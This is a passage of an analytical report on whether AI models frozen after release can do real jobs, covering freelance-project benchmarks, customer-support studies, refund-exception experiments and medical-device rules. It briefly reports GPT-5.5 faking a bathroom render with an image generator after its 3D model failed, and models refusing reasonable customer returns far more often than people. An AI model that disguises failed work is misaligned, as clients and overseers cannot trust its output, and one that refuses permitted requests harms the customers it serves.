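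People who had already learned on the job wrote the full prompts. An account manager who writes down which price list applies and what the customer expects is passing on in a few sentences what she learned over several years. GDPval therefore shows that a model can do many tasks without having learned on the job, as long as the brief comes from someone who has. In the Bun translation, Sumner wrote the brief for the coding agents. An employer who wanted to replace the account manager would need to get that information from somewhere else.

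Some of a model's recurring mistakes can be corrected with instructions that are written only once. Over half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote general instructions that told the model, among other things, to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. GPT-5 had checked its work this way 15% of the time, and the instructions raised that to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. Together with some changes to the software around the model, the instructions raised its win rate by about five percentage points. An employee would have learned about the black squares from the first complaint, whereas GPT-5 needed a person to notice the pattern and write a rule, which then applied to every occupation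 in the test.

Developers also seem able to improve, before release, how well AI systems find the right information in an untidy set of files. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and deliberately mixes the relevant files with duplicates and material from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham report a top score of 30% in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed a score of 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two scores may not be comparable, because Mercor has released a new version of the test, and an AI graded the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed. Still, a large part of the increase is probably real. But the answers in this test are always somewhere in the files, whereas employees often need to know things that are not in any file.

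### Whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, wanted to measure work that clients had bought. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They checked 550 projects, added some from elsewhere and kept 240. Each includes the brief, the client's files and the work the professional delivered. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633.

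The collection includes product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements, games and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, anything that requires a team or conversation with the client, and work that takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that graders could not inspect in a web browser, which removed a lot of ordinary programming. Brand and Burnham point out that this tilts the collection towards visual and audio work, where language models are weakest.

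Three people compared each AI result with the professional's, and the majority decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. At launch, the best system, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly small projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

The highest score is now much higher. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, had Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the increase comes from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham say the early agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it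 approved the work or the budget ran out. The model itself also matters. Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents but scored under 4%, and the three newest models got very different scores under the latest conditions. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more per token.

### Why clients would have refused the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that graders described in about 400 of the early evaluations. A piece of work could have several.

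| Problem | Share of AI work affected |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A freelancer wouldn't need six months with the client to get the video's length right, because the request stated it.

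The newer failures are subtler. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The Center for AI Safety thought Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but up close the prongs were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted it. Another client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to make a convincing picture instead. Both models did poor work, and GPT-5.5 was also dishonest. Months of work with the same jeweller might have taught a model which prongs he likes, but any competent designer would have known not to leave them crudely rounded, even without that experience.

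Freelancers also start with a brief and some files, often for a client they've never met, and a professional completed every one of these projects. If people can do the work without first spending months at the client, that is another reason not to blame the models' failures on a lack of learning on the job.

Patel could reply that the freelancers had learned a great deal from other clients, since they averaged 2,341 hours and 89 earlier jobs on Upwork. They did learn on the job, but mostly about animation or architecture in general, and a developer can build general skills into the next release. The best score rose more than sixfold in under a year, although no model learned from its own projects after release.

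If models failed mainly because they couldn't build on what they learned during a project, they should do worst on the longest projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer. This is fairly weak evidence, because short and long projects involve different kinds of work. Models may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person could transcribe quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding projects that take people a long time. On GDPval, models did do worse on longer tasks.

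The benchmark also leaves out client feedback, which real freelancers rely on. A client who disliked the prongs would normally send the ring back with a comment, and the designer would fix it. Without that step, the scores may understate what a patient client could get from the same model. They may also understate the value of remembering, since a human designer would apply the comment to the client's next ring.

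One result from the project suggests that learning from such work would be hard in any case. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted the same share of older models' work as the human graders did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human graders accepted 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, for example, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and the AI judge couldn't reliably use the software. A model that updated its weights based on this judge's verdicts would learn from many failures as if they were successes. Until AI judges improve, continual learning in this kind of work would need a person to say which projects went well, which paying clients already do when they accept or refuse them.

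### What customers pay for frozen models

Buyers show that they find frozen models valuable by paying for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes revenue growth at the leading AI companies in 2025 as historically fast. Some of the figures come from the companies, including Amodei's $10 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for 2025 at over $20 billion. More recent figures deserve more caution because they rest on unnamed sources. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September that OpenAI was near $70 billion.

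If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, which is roughly a seventh of the first of Amodei's trillions and about 0.3% of what Patel says the world spends on wages. This revenue is strong evidence that customers find frozen models good enough for something. It also understates the benefit to users, many of whom would pay more than they do. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the value users get beyond what they pay, called consumer surplus, had reached $172 billion a year in the United States alone by early 2026.

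But customers may be buying help with tasks rather than replacements for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from her employer, Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The result comes from one small research organisation, but it shows that a product can sell extremely well and still fall short of what an employer would want from a member of staff. AI doesn't seem to be simply replacing freelancers either. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies would prefer this finding to one of job losses.

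It's also hard to say how much of the revenue any single frozen model could earn, because developers replace their models so often. Epoch AI has found that a model stays at the top of its index for a median of about seven weeks. Some of those changes come from competitors, so one company's customers may wait longer for a new model, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra in less than three months. A customer who signs a contract today is paying partly for the current model and partly for the better ones she expects by next year. She may even build a product around something the current model does badly, because she thinks its successor will do it well.

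This hardly matters for Amodei's forecast, because he never assumed that developers would stop releasing models. Revenue is a fair test of an industry that sells frozen models and keeps replacing them, but it is weak evidence about Patel's estimate for a world where progress stalls, because no customer has yet had to plan for that.

If no better models came out, the last good model might keep earning money for years, since customers would have nothing better to switch to. A model that stayed frozen while its rivals improved would probably lose its customers within months, even if it worked as well as on the day they signed up. Today's revenue figures don't separate these cases. The most useful evidence would come from customers who stay with an old version after a better one comes out at the same price, although some of them will only be avoiding the trouble of switching.

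## Customer support and the value of experience

Customer support centres record every conversation and count how many problems each worker solves, so researchers can measure how much experience improves a worker's performance and how much of that improvement a model can provide instead.

### How quickly support workers improve

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat from small business owners in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. Without AI, new workers solved about 1.8 problems an hour, and those with eight to ten months on the job solved about 2.5, nearly 40% more. Part of that difference may come from weaker workers leaving, since turnover in this industry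 is high.

The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Only two people ran the training sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who had the assistant with similar workers who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average.

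The least experienced and least skilled workers gained the most. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience solved no more than before. Output rose by 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers but did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth, whose customers became slightly less satisfied.

Newcomers who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, instead of eight to ten months, and passed 3 an hour after five months. As a rough illustration, a newcomer who works 160 hours a month, improves at a steady rate and takes nine months to reach 2.5 an hour would solve about 500 fewer problems in that time than an experienced colleague. If the assistant cut the nine months to two, the shortfall would be about 110, nearly four-fifths smaller.

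However, newcomers with the assistant also began at about 1.8. Even with good suggestions on the screen, they needed two months to become as productive as an experienced worker, and they kept improving after that. Workers still had to learn on the job, though the assistant made this much faster.

### Whose experience the assistant passed on

The assistant's developer had fine-tuned it for this one firm, using past conversations labelled with whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. Conversations handled by the best workers counted for more in training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread these workers' habits to everyone else, including habits that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before proposing a solution.

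Two other results fit this explanation. After the firm introduced the assistant, the least skilled workers began to write more like the most skilled. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because customers may also have started asking about different things. The assistant also shortened chats the most for moderately rare problems, by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. A typical worker had seen few of these problems, but the firm as a whole had seen enough to train a model.

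When the assistant stopped working, as it sometimes did for minutes or hours, workers' chats still took 15–25% less time than before they had it. This suggests that they had learned from the assistant, because workers who had merely copied its suggestions should have gone back to their old speed. The effect was small after one month of use and larger after three, and it appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during outages may have been unusual.

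This study supports both sides of the argument about frozen models. The assistant did not learn from chats while helping with them, yet it gave newcomers much of what normally takes months to learn, which supports Amodei. But it could do this only because it was trained on conversations handled by people who had already learned the job at that firm, which supports Patel. A new company with no experienced staff would have had no such conversations to train it on.

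The assistant's maker also kept updating it with newer chats. Workers who got a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who got an earlier one, so the updates made little measurable difference over this short period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the firm's product was fairly stable, and that an assistant trained on old chats could spread outdated advice where products change quickly.

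The study also raises a concern about where future training data will come from. The best workers followed more and more of the AI's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, the next version of the AI will have fewer new solutions to learn from. The study found no decline in new solutions, but it was probably too short to detect one. One possible remedy is to pay workers for the training examples they produce as well as for the customers they help.

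An experiment at the online retailer Alibaba makes it less clear why the best workers got worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant made chats only 1.1% shorter, compared with 8.5% in the earlier study, and workers used its suggestions in about a fifth of chats. Weaker workers again gained most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and had more customers return with the same problem. But these top workers used the suggestions less than others and trusted them less, so they probably didn't get worse by relying on the AI too much. Ni and colleagues think the suggestions disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once.

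### AI agents that handle cases alone

Many companies now let AI answer customers directly and send only some cases to people. Mint's *Can AI outperform humans?* reports that Airbnb's AI agent handled about a third of support requests in North America in February 2026. By August it was resolving nearly 45% of inquiries, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026). AI Founders' *Airbnb's AI Now Solves Nearly Half Its Support Issues* (2026) cautions that the 45% covers only conversations that start with the bot, so the agent's share of all support work is smaller. Still, support cost per booking fell by roughly 16%, so the agent is probably doing useful work.

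The software company Intercom sells a support agent called Fin to other businesses. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* reported that Fin resolved an average of 51% of cases. Intercom later reported 67% across more than 7,000 customers, and Fin's website now lists 76% across more than 12,000. These are sales claims, and Intercom has tied its revenue to the number of resolutions, so it has a reason to count generously. Customers also sometimes still have a problem after their case is closed. At Alibaba, 38% of customers who had chatted with a human worker came back about the same issue within three days.

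Intercom also claims on its website that Fin gets better the more it is used, with its resolution rate rising by 1% every month. On an earlier page, the company credited the improvement to its own AI group, which runs hundreds of experiments on the product. If Fin still improves this way, Intercom's engineers do much of the learning that an employee would do on the job, and every customer gets the result in the next version.

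Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, has published a more detailed account. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that the bank tested on live customers. The share of cases that the card-delivery agent resolved without human help was 29 percentage points higher than for earlier versions. Its satisfaction score, based on whether customers would recommend the service, rose by 37 points, to 10 points below that of expert human staff. The gap with human staff was larger in debt management, the hardest of the five areas.

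The comparison with human staff probably makes the AI look better than it is, since an AI agent that is unsure passes the case to a person. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise its AI's satisfaction score by having it keep the easy cases and hand over the hard ones. Handing over the right cases is also a skill. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions upset customers and directs them to the right help. More than 90% of the cases it handed to people needed a person, and it handed over more than 90% of all the cases that did. If people receive only the cases that need them, new staff will have to start on difficult problems without first practising on simple ones such as password resets.

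### How new information reaches the agent

Nubank turned the written procedures for its human staff into step-by-step instructions for its AI agents, each with its own version number. For a missing card, the agent greets the customer, looks up the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if the missing one doesn't turn up. To change the procedure, an expert edits the instructions, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. AI judges then score the new version on real or simulated conversations, and if it does at least as well as the old one, the bank tries it on live customers.

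*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a similar system. Software finds the current help pages and business rules for each question and gives them to the model, while ordinary program code enforces the rules on when a person must take over. This has clear advantages over retraining as a way to supply facts, because a new rule applies as soon as someone publishes it, and a manager can check which page an answer came from.

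Someone still has to notice when the page a worker needs doesn't exist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a trial at Airbnb in which 40 support workers received suggested replies from a model and corrected them as they worked. The workers also flagged missing information, including good practices that nobody had written down. When these flags were checked, agreement was 76.5% for those made during the conversation and 63.9% for those made afterwards, perhaps because people soon forget what they relied on.

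Airbnb used the feedback to retrain the models that search for documents and write replies, and cut the time between versions from three months to weeks. The search went from finding 63% of relevant documents to finding 71%, although retraining on feedback collected the old way had already raised the figure to 67%. Mixing old and new examples worked better than training on new ones alone, even for recent cases. This is periodic retraining, and it depends on people who still handle customers themselves. As the AI takes over more conversations, fewer workers will be able to notice what it lacks.

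### A new refund rule and new exceptions

Suppose an online shoe shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. An employee edits the policy page, states which orders the new rule covers, and deletes the old version. The AI agent looks up the page, and the next customer who asks about a return on day 20 gets the correct answer. A document lookup is enough to handle this sudden drift.

The shop also wants sensible exceptions. Under the old rule staff rarely made any, because 30 days was enough for almost everyone. Now they hear from a customer whose parcel spent a week with a neighbour, one who was in hospital, and one who has sent back eleven of his last twelve orders. The policy page doesn't cover any of these cases. A model trained on the shop's old chats would probably be too strict, because they show staff refusing customers who had twice as long to decide.

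Models can be too strict even without such training. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people and models about a shop that accepts returns only in original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) would accept the return, but the models usually refused. The models also refused more often than people across most of ten scenarios, each with six versions that broke the rule to different degrees. Fine-tuning the models on human decisions helped, but asking them to reason from an ethical theory made little difference. The table shows the average difference between the models' and people's refusal rates.

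| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes-or-no decisions | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

GPT-4o needed only 50 explanations per scenario, and both models applied some of what they learned to unrelated scenarios. Developers can therefore teach a good deal of common sense about exceptions before release, and newer models may already have more of it. The shop could also store past decisions and the reasons for them, and have the agent look up the most similar ones. DiSorbo and colleagues did not include this in their comparison, but it would be cheaper to try than fine-tuning.

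But stored decisions are only as good as the judgement behind them, and the ordinary person's answer may not be right for this shop. Suppose a refund costs the shop $30, because it pays back $80 and resells the shoes for $50, and a customer who stays brings in $150 of future profit. Making an exception is profitable if refusing would raise the chance of losing the customer by more than 30/150, or 20 percentage points. The manager can write that formula into the policy, but nobody knows how customers will react to refusals under the new limit until the shop tries it.

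The shop could find out by granting half of the borderline requests at random and tracking who orders again. If half of the refused customers and a quarter of the refunded ones never return, refusing raises the share of customers lost by 25 percentage points, so exceptions are profitable. To measure that difference to within five points either way at 95% confidence, the shop needs about 670 customers in each group. With 20 borderline requests a day, it would have enough cases in 67 days, then need to wait perhaps a few months for repeat orders.

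If 50 human workers shared those requests, each would need more than 13 years to see as many. No worker could learn the answer from her own cases, but a company that records all the cases can learn it within a year and add it to the agent's instructions in one sentence. Retraining is worthwhile only if the agent still judges badly even when it is given the instructions and similar past cases.

The shop would have to choose carefully what the agent learns from. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes a test in which a support agent's memory shows that refunds satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy only 2%. A customer then asks what the exchange policy is. An agent that followed its record would offer a refund to someone who only had a question. Updating the weights on the same satisfaction scores would teach it to do the same, so the shop would also need to count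 the cost of each refund.

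## Medical software that regulators keep fixed

Hospitals can't experiment on patients as freely as an online shop can test a refund rule on customers, where each mistake costs the shop a few dollars. Regulators therefore want evidence about medical software before doctors rely on it. That evidence applies to one version of the software. An algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out.

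Companies have built a sizeable industry under this constraint. The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 AI-enabled devices in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. The agency's public list had 1,614 entries after the September 2026 update, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list counts products, so it doesn't show how much hospitals use them.

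### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm *locked* if it gives the same result each time it gets the same input and does not change with use. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process.

By this definition, freezing the weights is not enough to lock a product. If a frozen model reads its own notes on earlier patients, it can give different answers for the same scan in January and June. A regulator would have much the same reasons to ask for a new test as after retraining, so notes are a less convenient substitute for continual learning in a hospital than in an office. A language model that picks its words partly at random isn't strictly locked either. The FDA had authorised no device based on a large language model by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved,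 AI-Based Medical Devices*.

FDA now treats the distinction between locked and adaptive devices as a matter of degree. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's rules on updates, describes a device as primarily locked if its maker updates it once a year or less. At the other extreme are devices that adapt continuously to new data during use. FDA also asks whether software or people will put each change into effect, and whether all customers will get the same change or each hospital will get its own.

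FDA does not forbid medical software from learning in use. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, an official confirmed that the rules cover "continuously learning or adaptive AI". But FDA suggests that makers set boundaries on what an automatic update may change, and urges them to discuss such plans with the agency before applying. The examples in the guidance are all hypothetical, so none shows a device that FDA has allowed to learn in use.

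### Getting permission for a change in advance

A maker normally has to file a new application before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the cost model at the start of this report, this requirement raises the cost of retraining and the delay. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a maker can avoid many of these applications by submitting a *predetermined change control plan*, which FDA reviews together with the device. The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the December 2024 text and keeps the same three parts.

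A hypothetical example FDA gave in 2024 shows how a plan works. A monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants fewer false alarms. The first part of the plan describes the change, which is to retrain the model on more data while keeping its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it catches, within a stated margin of the original. The second part sets out where new data will come from, what will trigger retraining (such as a certain amount of new data, or drift), and how the maker will test the result and tell users. The third part weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

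The maker must keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. If the retrained model misses its targets and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

FDA leaves the numbers in this example blank, so the following ones are invented. Suppose that the plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most 3 percentage points, and that the maker runs both versions on the same *n* episodes of instability. The old version catches *b* episodes that the new one misses, and the new version catches *c* that the old one misses. The estimated change in sensitivity is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, with a standard error of

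√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above −3 points.

| Episodes (*n*) | Only the old version catches (*b*) | Only the new version catches (*c*) | Change in sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | −1 point | −2.4 to +0.4 | Pass |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | −1 point | −4.1 to +2.1 | Fail |

The estimated change is the same in both rows, but 200 episodes are too few to rule out a larger loss. A big manufacturer can collect a thousand episodes from many hospitals, but a single hospital whose monitor learned from its own patients might need years to collect enough to check one update.

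The FDA expects makers to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass while making a monitor one point worse, leaving it ten points worse overall.

The maker needs a new application when a change goes beyond the plan. In FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not. The maker can't advertise this ability under the existing plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. If a maker departs from its plan, FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it.

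A real update to Fibresolve, a locked system that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause), followed the same pattern. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) on patients not in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in each subgroup of patients.

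Most makers don't yet have such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI-enabled devices from 2024, of which only 28 (16.7%) had one. The share may have risen since, because the FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December 2024. But plans are optional, and a company that expects few changes to its model may prefer to file an application when a change requires one.

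### European rules on learning after sale

Most AI tools that support diagnosis fall into class IIa or IIb under EU medical device law, according to *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*. An outside body must check devices in these classes, and AI in them is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act also explicitly mentions systems that keep learning after sale.

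Under Article 43, the provider of a high-risk system must have the system reassessed for compliance after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This is close to FDA's approach. Both allow a model to learn what its maker foresaw, but neither lets it freely learn things nobody had thought to list, and the ability to learn such things is much of what Patel values in his editors.

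Article 15 requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a breast-screening model gives one kind of tumour scores that are too low, and the hospital sends low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists then find fewer of these tumours. The mammograms with missed tumours are labelled healthy in the training data, so the next update scores this kind of tumour even lower.

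These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### A fixed model in Swedish breast screening

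The best evidence on what a fixed medical model can achieve comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

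The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Their main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. This is a better test than counting detected tumours, because a programme can raise that count by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

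| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, and the detection rates come from an earlier analysis. The difference in interval cancers was only about 11 women and could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not worse, and it did. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

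The model did not learn from these women during the trial, yet it saved nearly half of the reading work without a measurable loss of quality. However, at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, and people decided whom to call back. The trial covered one product in one country, and it shows that a frozen model can take over much of a task, but not that it can do the radiologist's job.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

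The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. When the trial's final results came out in January 2026, hospitals had been able to buy version 2.1 for about a year. A trial that counts cancers appearing up to two years after screening has to wait at least that long for its final results, so those results may always describe an older product.

A cheaper study can partly fill the gap, because both versions of the model are fixed and can read the same old images. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018 with known outcomes.

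| Share with the highest score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false alarms | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version's clearly better result in the second row mostly shows closer agreement with radiologists, because they had already found these cancers without AI. The new version was no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not yet have seen.

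The update also raised 23 interval cancers to the highest score and lowered 24 from it, which the averages don't show. In a clinic that gave two readings only to the highest scores, some women would have gained a second reader and others would have lost one. Larsen and colleagues could find this out in advance, without risk to any patient. If the model had changed every day, they would have had to test one day's version, and the clinic would have stopped using it by the time they finished.

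### Failure at a new hospital and decline at an old one

A fixed model can fail because it never suited a hospital, or because something changed after it arrived. These failures can look the same to a doctor, but they need different remedies. A hospital can tell them apart by measuring accuracy in the first weeks of use and again later:

*total shortfall* = (*accuracy in development* − *accuracy on arrival*) + (*accuracy on arrival* − *accuracy now*)

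A well-known case of the first kind is a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems. The model was meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. FDA had not reviewed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, and random guessing would get 0.5. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

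Learning on the job might eventually have improved the model, but patients would have been at risk in the meantime. The hospital could have found the problem before anyone saw an alert by testing the model on past patient records. Such checks matter for better products too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an average AUC of about 0.89 across studies, but an expected range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

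*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial model on several years of past examinations from one British region. The model was a poor fit for the region from the start. With the cut-off score it came with, it would have called back 48.3% of women for more tests, whereas radiologists called back 5.0%. Choosing a cut-off based on local data reduced the model's rate to 13.0%.

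Then the screening service upgraded the software on its mammography machines, and the model's recall rate roughly tripled because the images had changed, even though the women had not. De Vries and colleagues corrected this with a separate cut-off for each version of the machine software. Neither correction changed the model's weights. Such simple fixes don't always work. The study of skin images that describes the EU device classes also found that a model's risk estimates became miscalibrated in a different group of patients, and that adjusting a single number locally did not reliably correct them.

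A model's performance can also decline slowly. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and followed their accuracy for nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk, partly because the injury became less common. The neural network and one other machine learning method drifted less than the simpler statistical models. Drift this slow leaves plenty of time for periodic retraining if someone measures it. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans for this purpose.

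### Why makers retrain in steps

In *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, an expert group on heart monitoring recommends retraining models periodically, with devices collecting data for the next version while the current model stays frozen. In breast screening, faster updates would gain little because the model's worst mistakes, which would teach it the most, are discovered late. A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a woman called back by a radiologist has cancer, so the model could learn from these cases quickly. But if the radiologist and the model both miss a tumour, nobody may know for up to two years.

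Rare harms are also easier to detect when many patients are treated with the same version. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000, a maker must follow about 30,000 patients. This takes a month if hospitals sharing one version use it on a total of 1,000 patients a day. A hospital that uses its own locally trained version on 20 patients a day would need about four years, and could not change the version during that time.

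A maker could automate the checking by testing each night's version on hidden data and releasing it only if it passed. This is probably the best case for continual learning in medicine, and FDA's rules leave room for it. But with the 95% interval used for the patient monitor, a version exactly at the limit would still pass about 2.5% of the time. A model that stayed at that limit would pass about once in ten years with four updates a year, and about nine times a year with daily updates. These figures assume fresh test data each time. If the maker reuses the same data, it gradually learns which changes pass that test, and the results become less trustworthy.

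Fixed versions also make it easier to undo a mistake. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and whether they will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and report results that differ in a clinically meaningful way. A maker of a continually learning device could save daily copies, but before restoring one it would have to find the day the fault began, perhaps separately for each hospital.

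Sometimes no earlier version of the model works either, for example when a software update to the imaging machine changes every image. The hospital then has to stop using the model until the manufacturer supplies a fix. A Swedish clinic could go back to having two radiologists read each mammogram, unless it had already cut radiologists because the model reduced their reading workload by 44%.

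## Factory maintenance and advertising, where the task keeps changing

Factories may change their products more often than hospitals replace their scanners, and an online advertising system gets new advertisements all day. Keeping up with the task through retraining is hardest in this kind of work.

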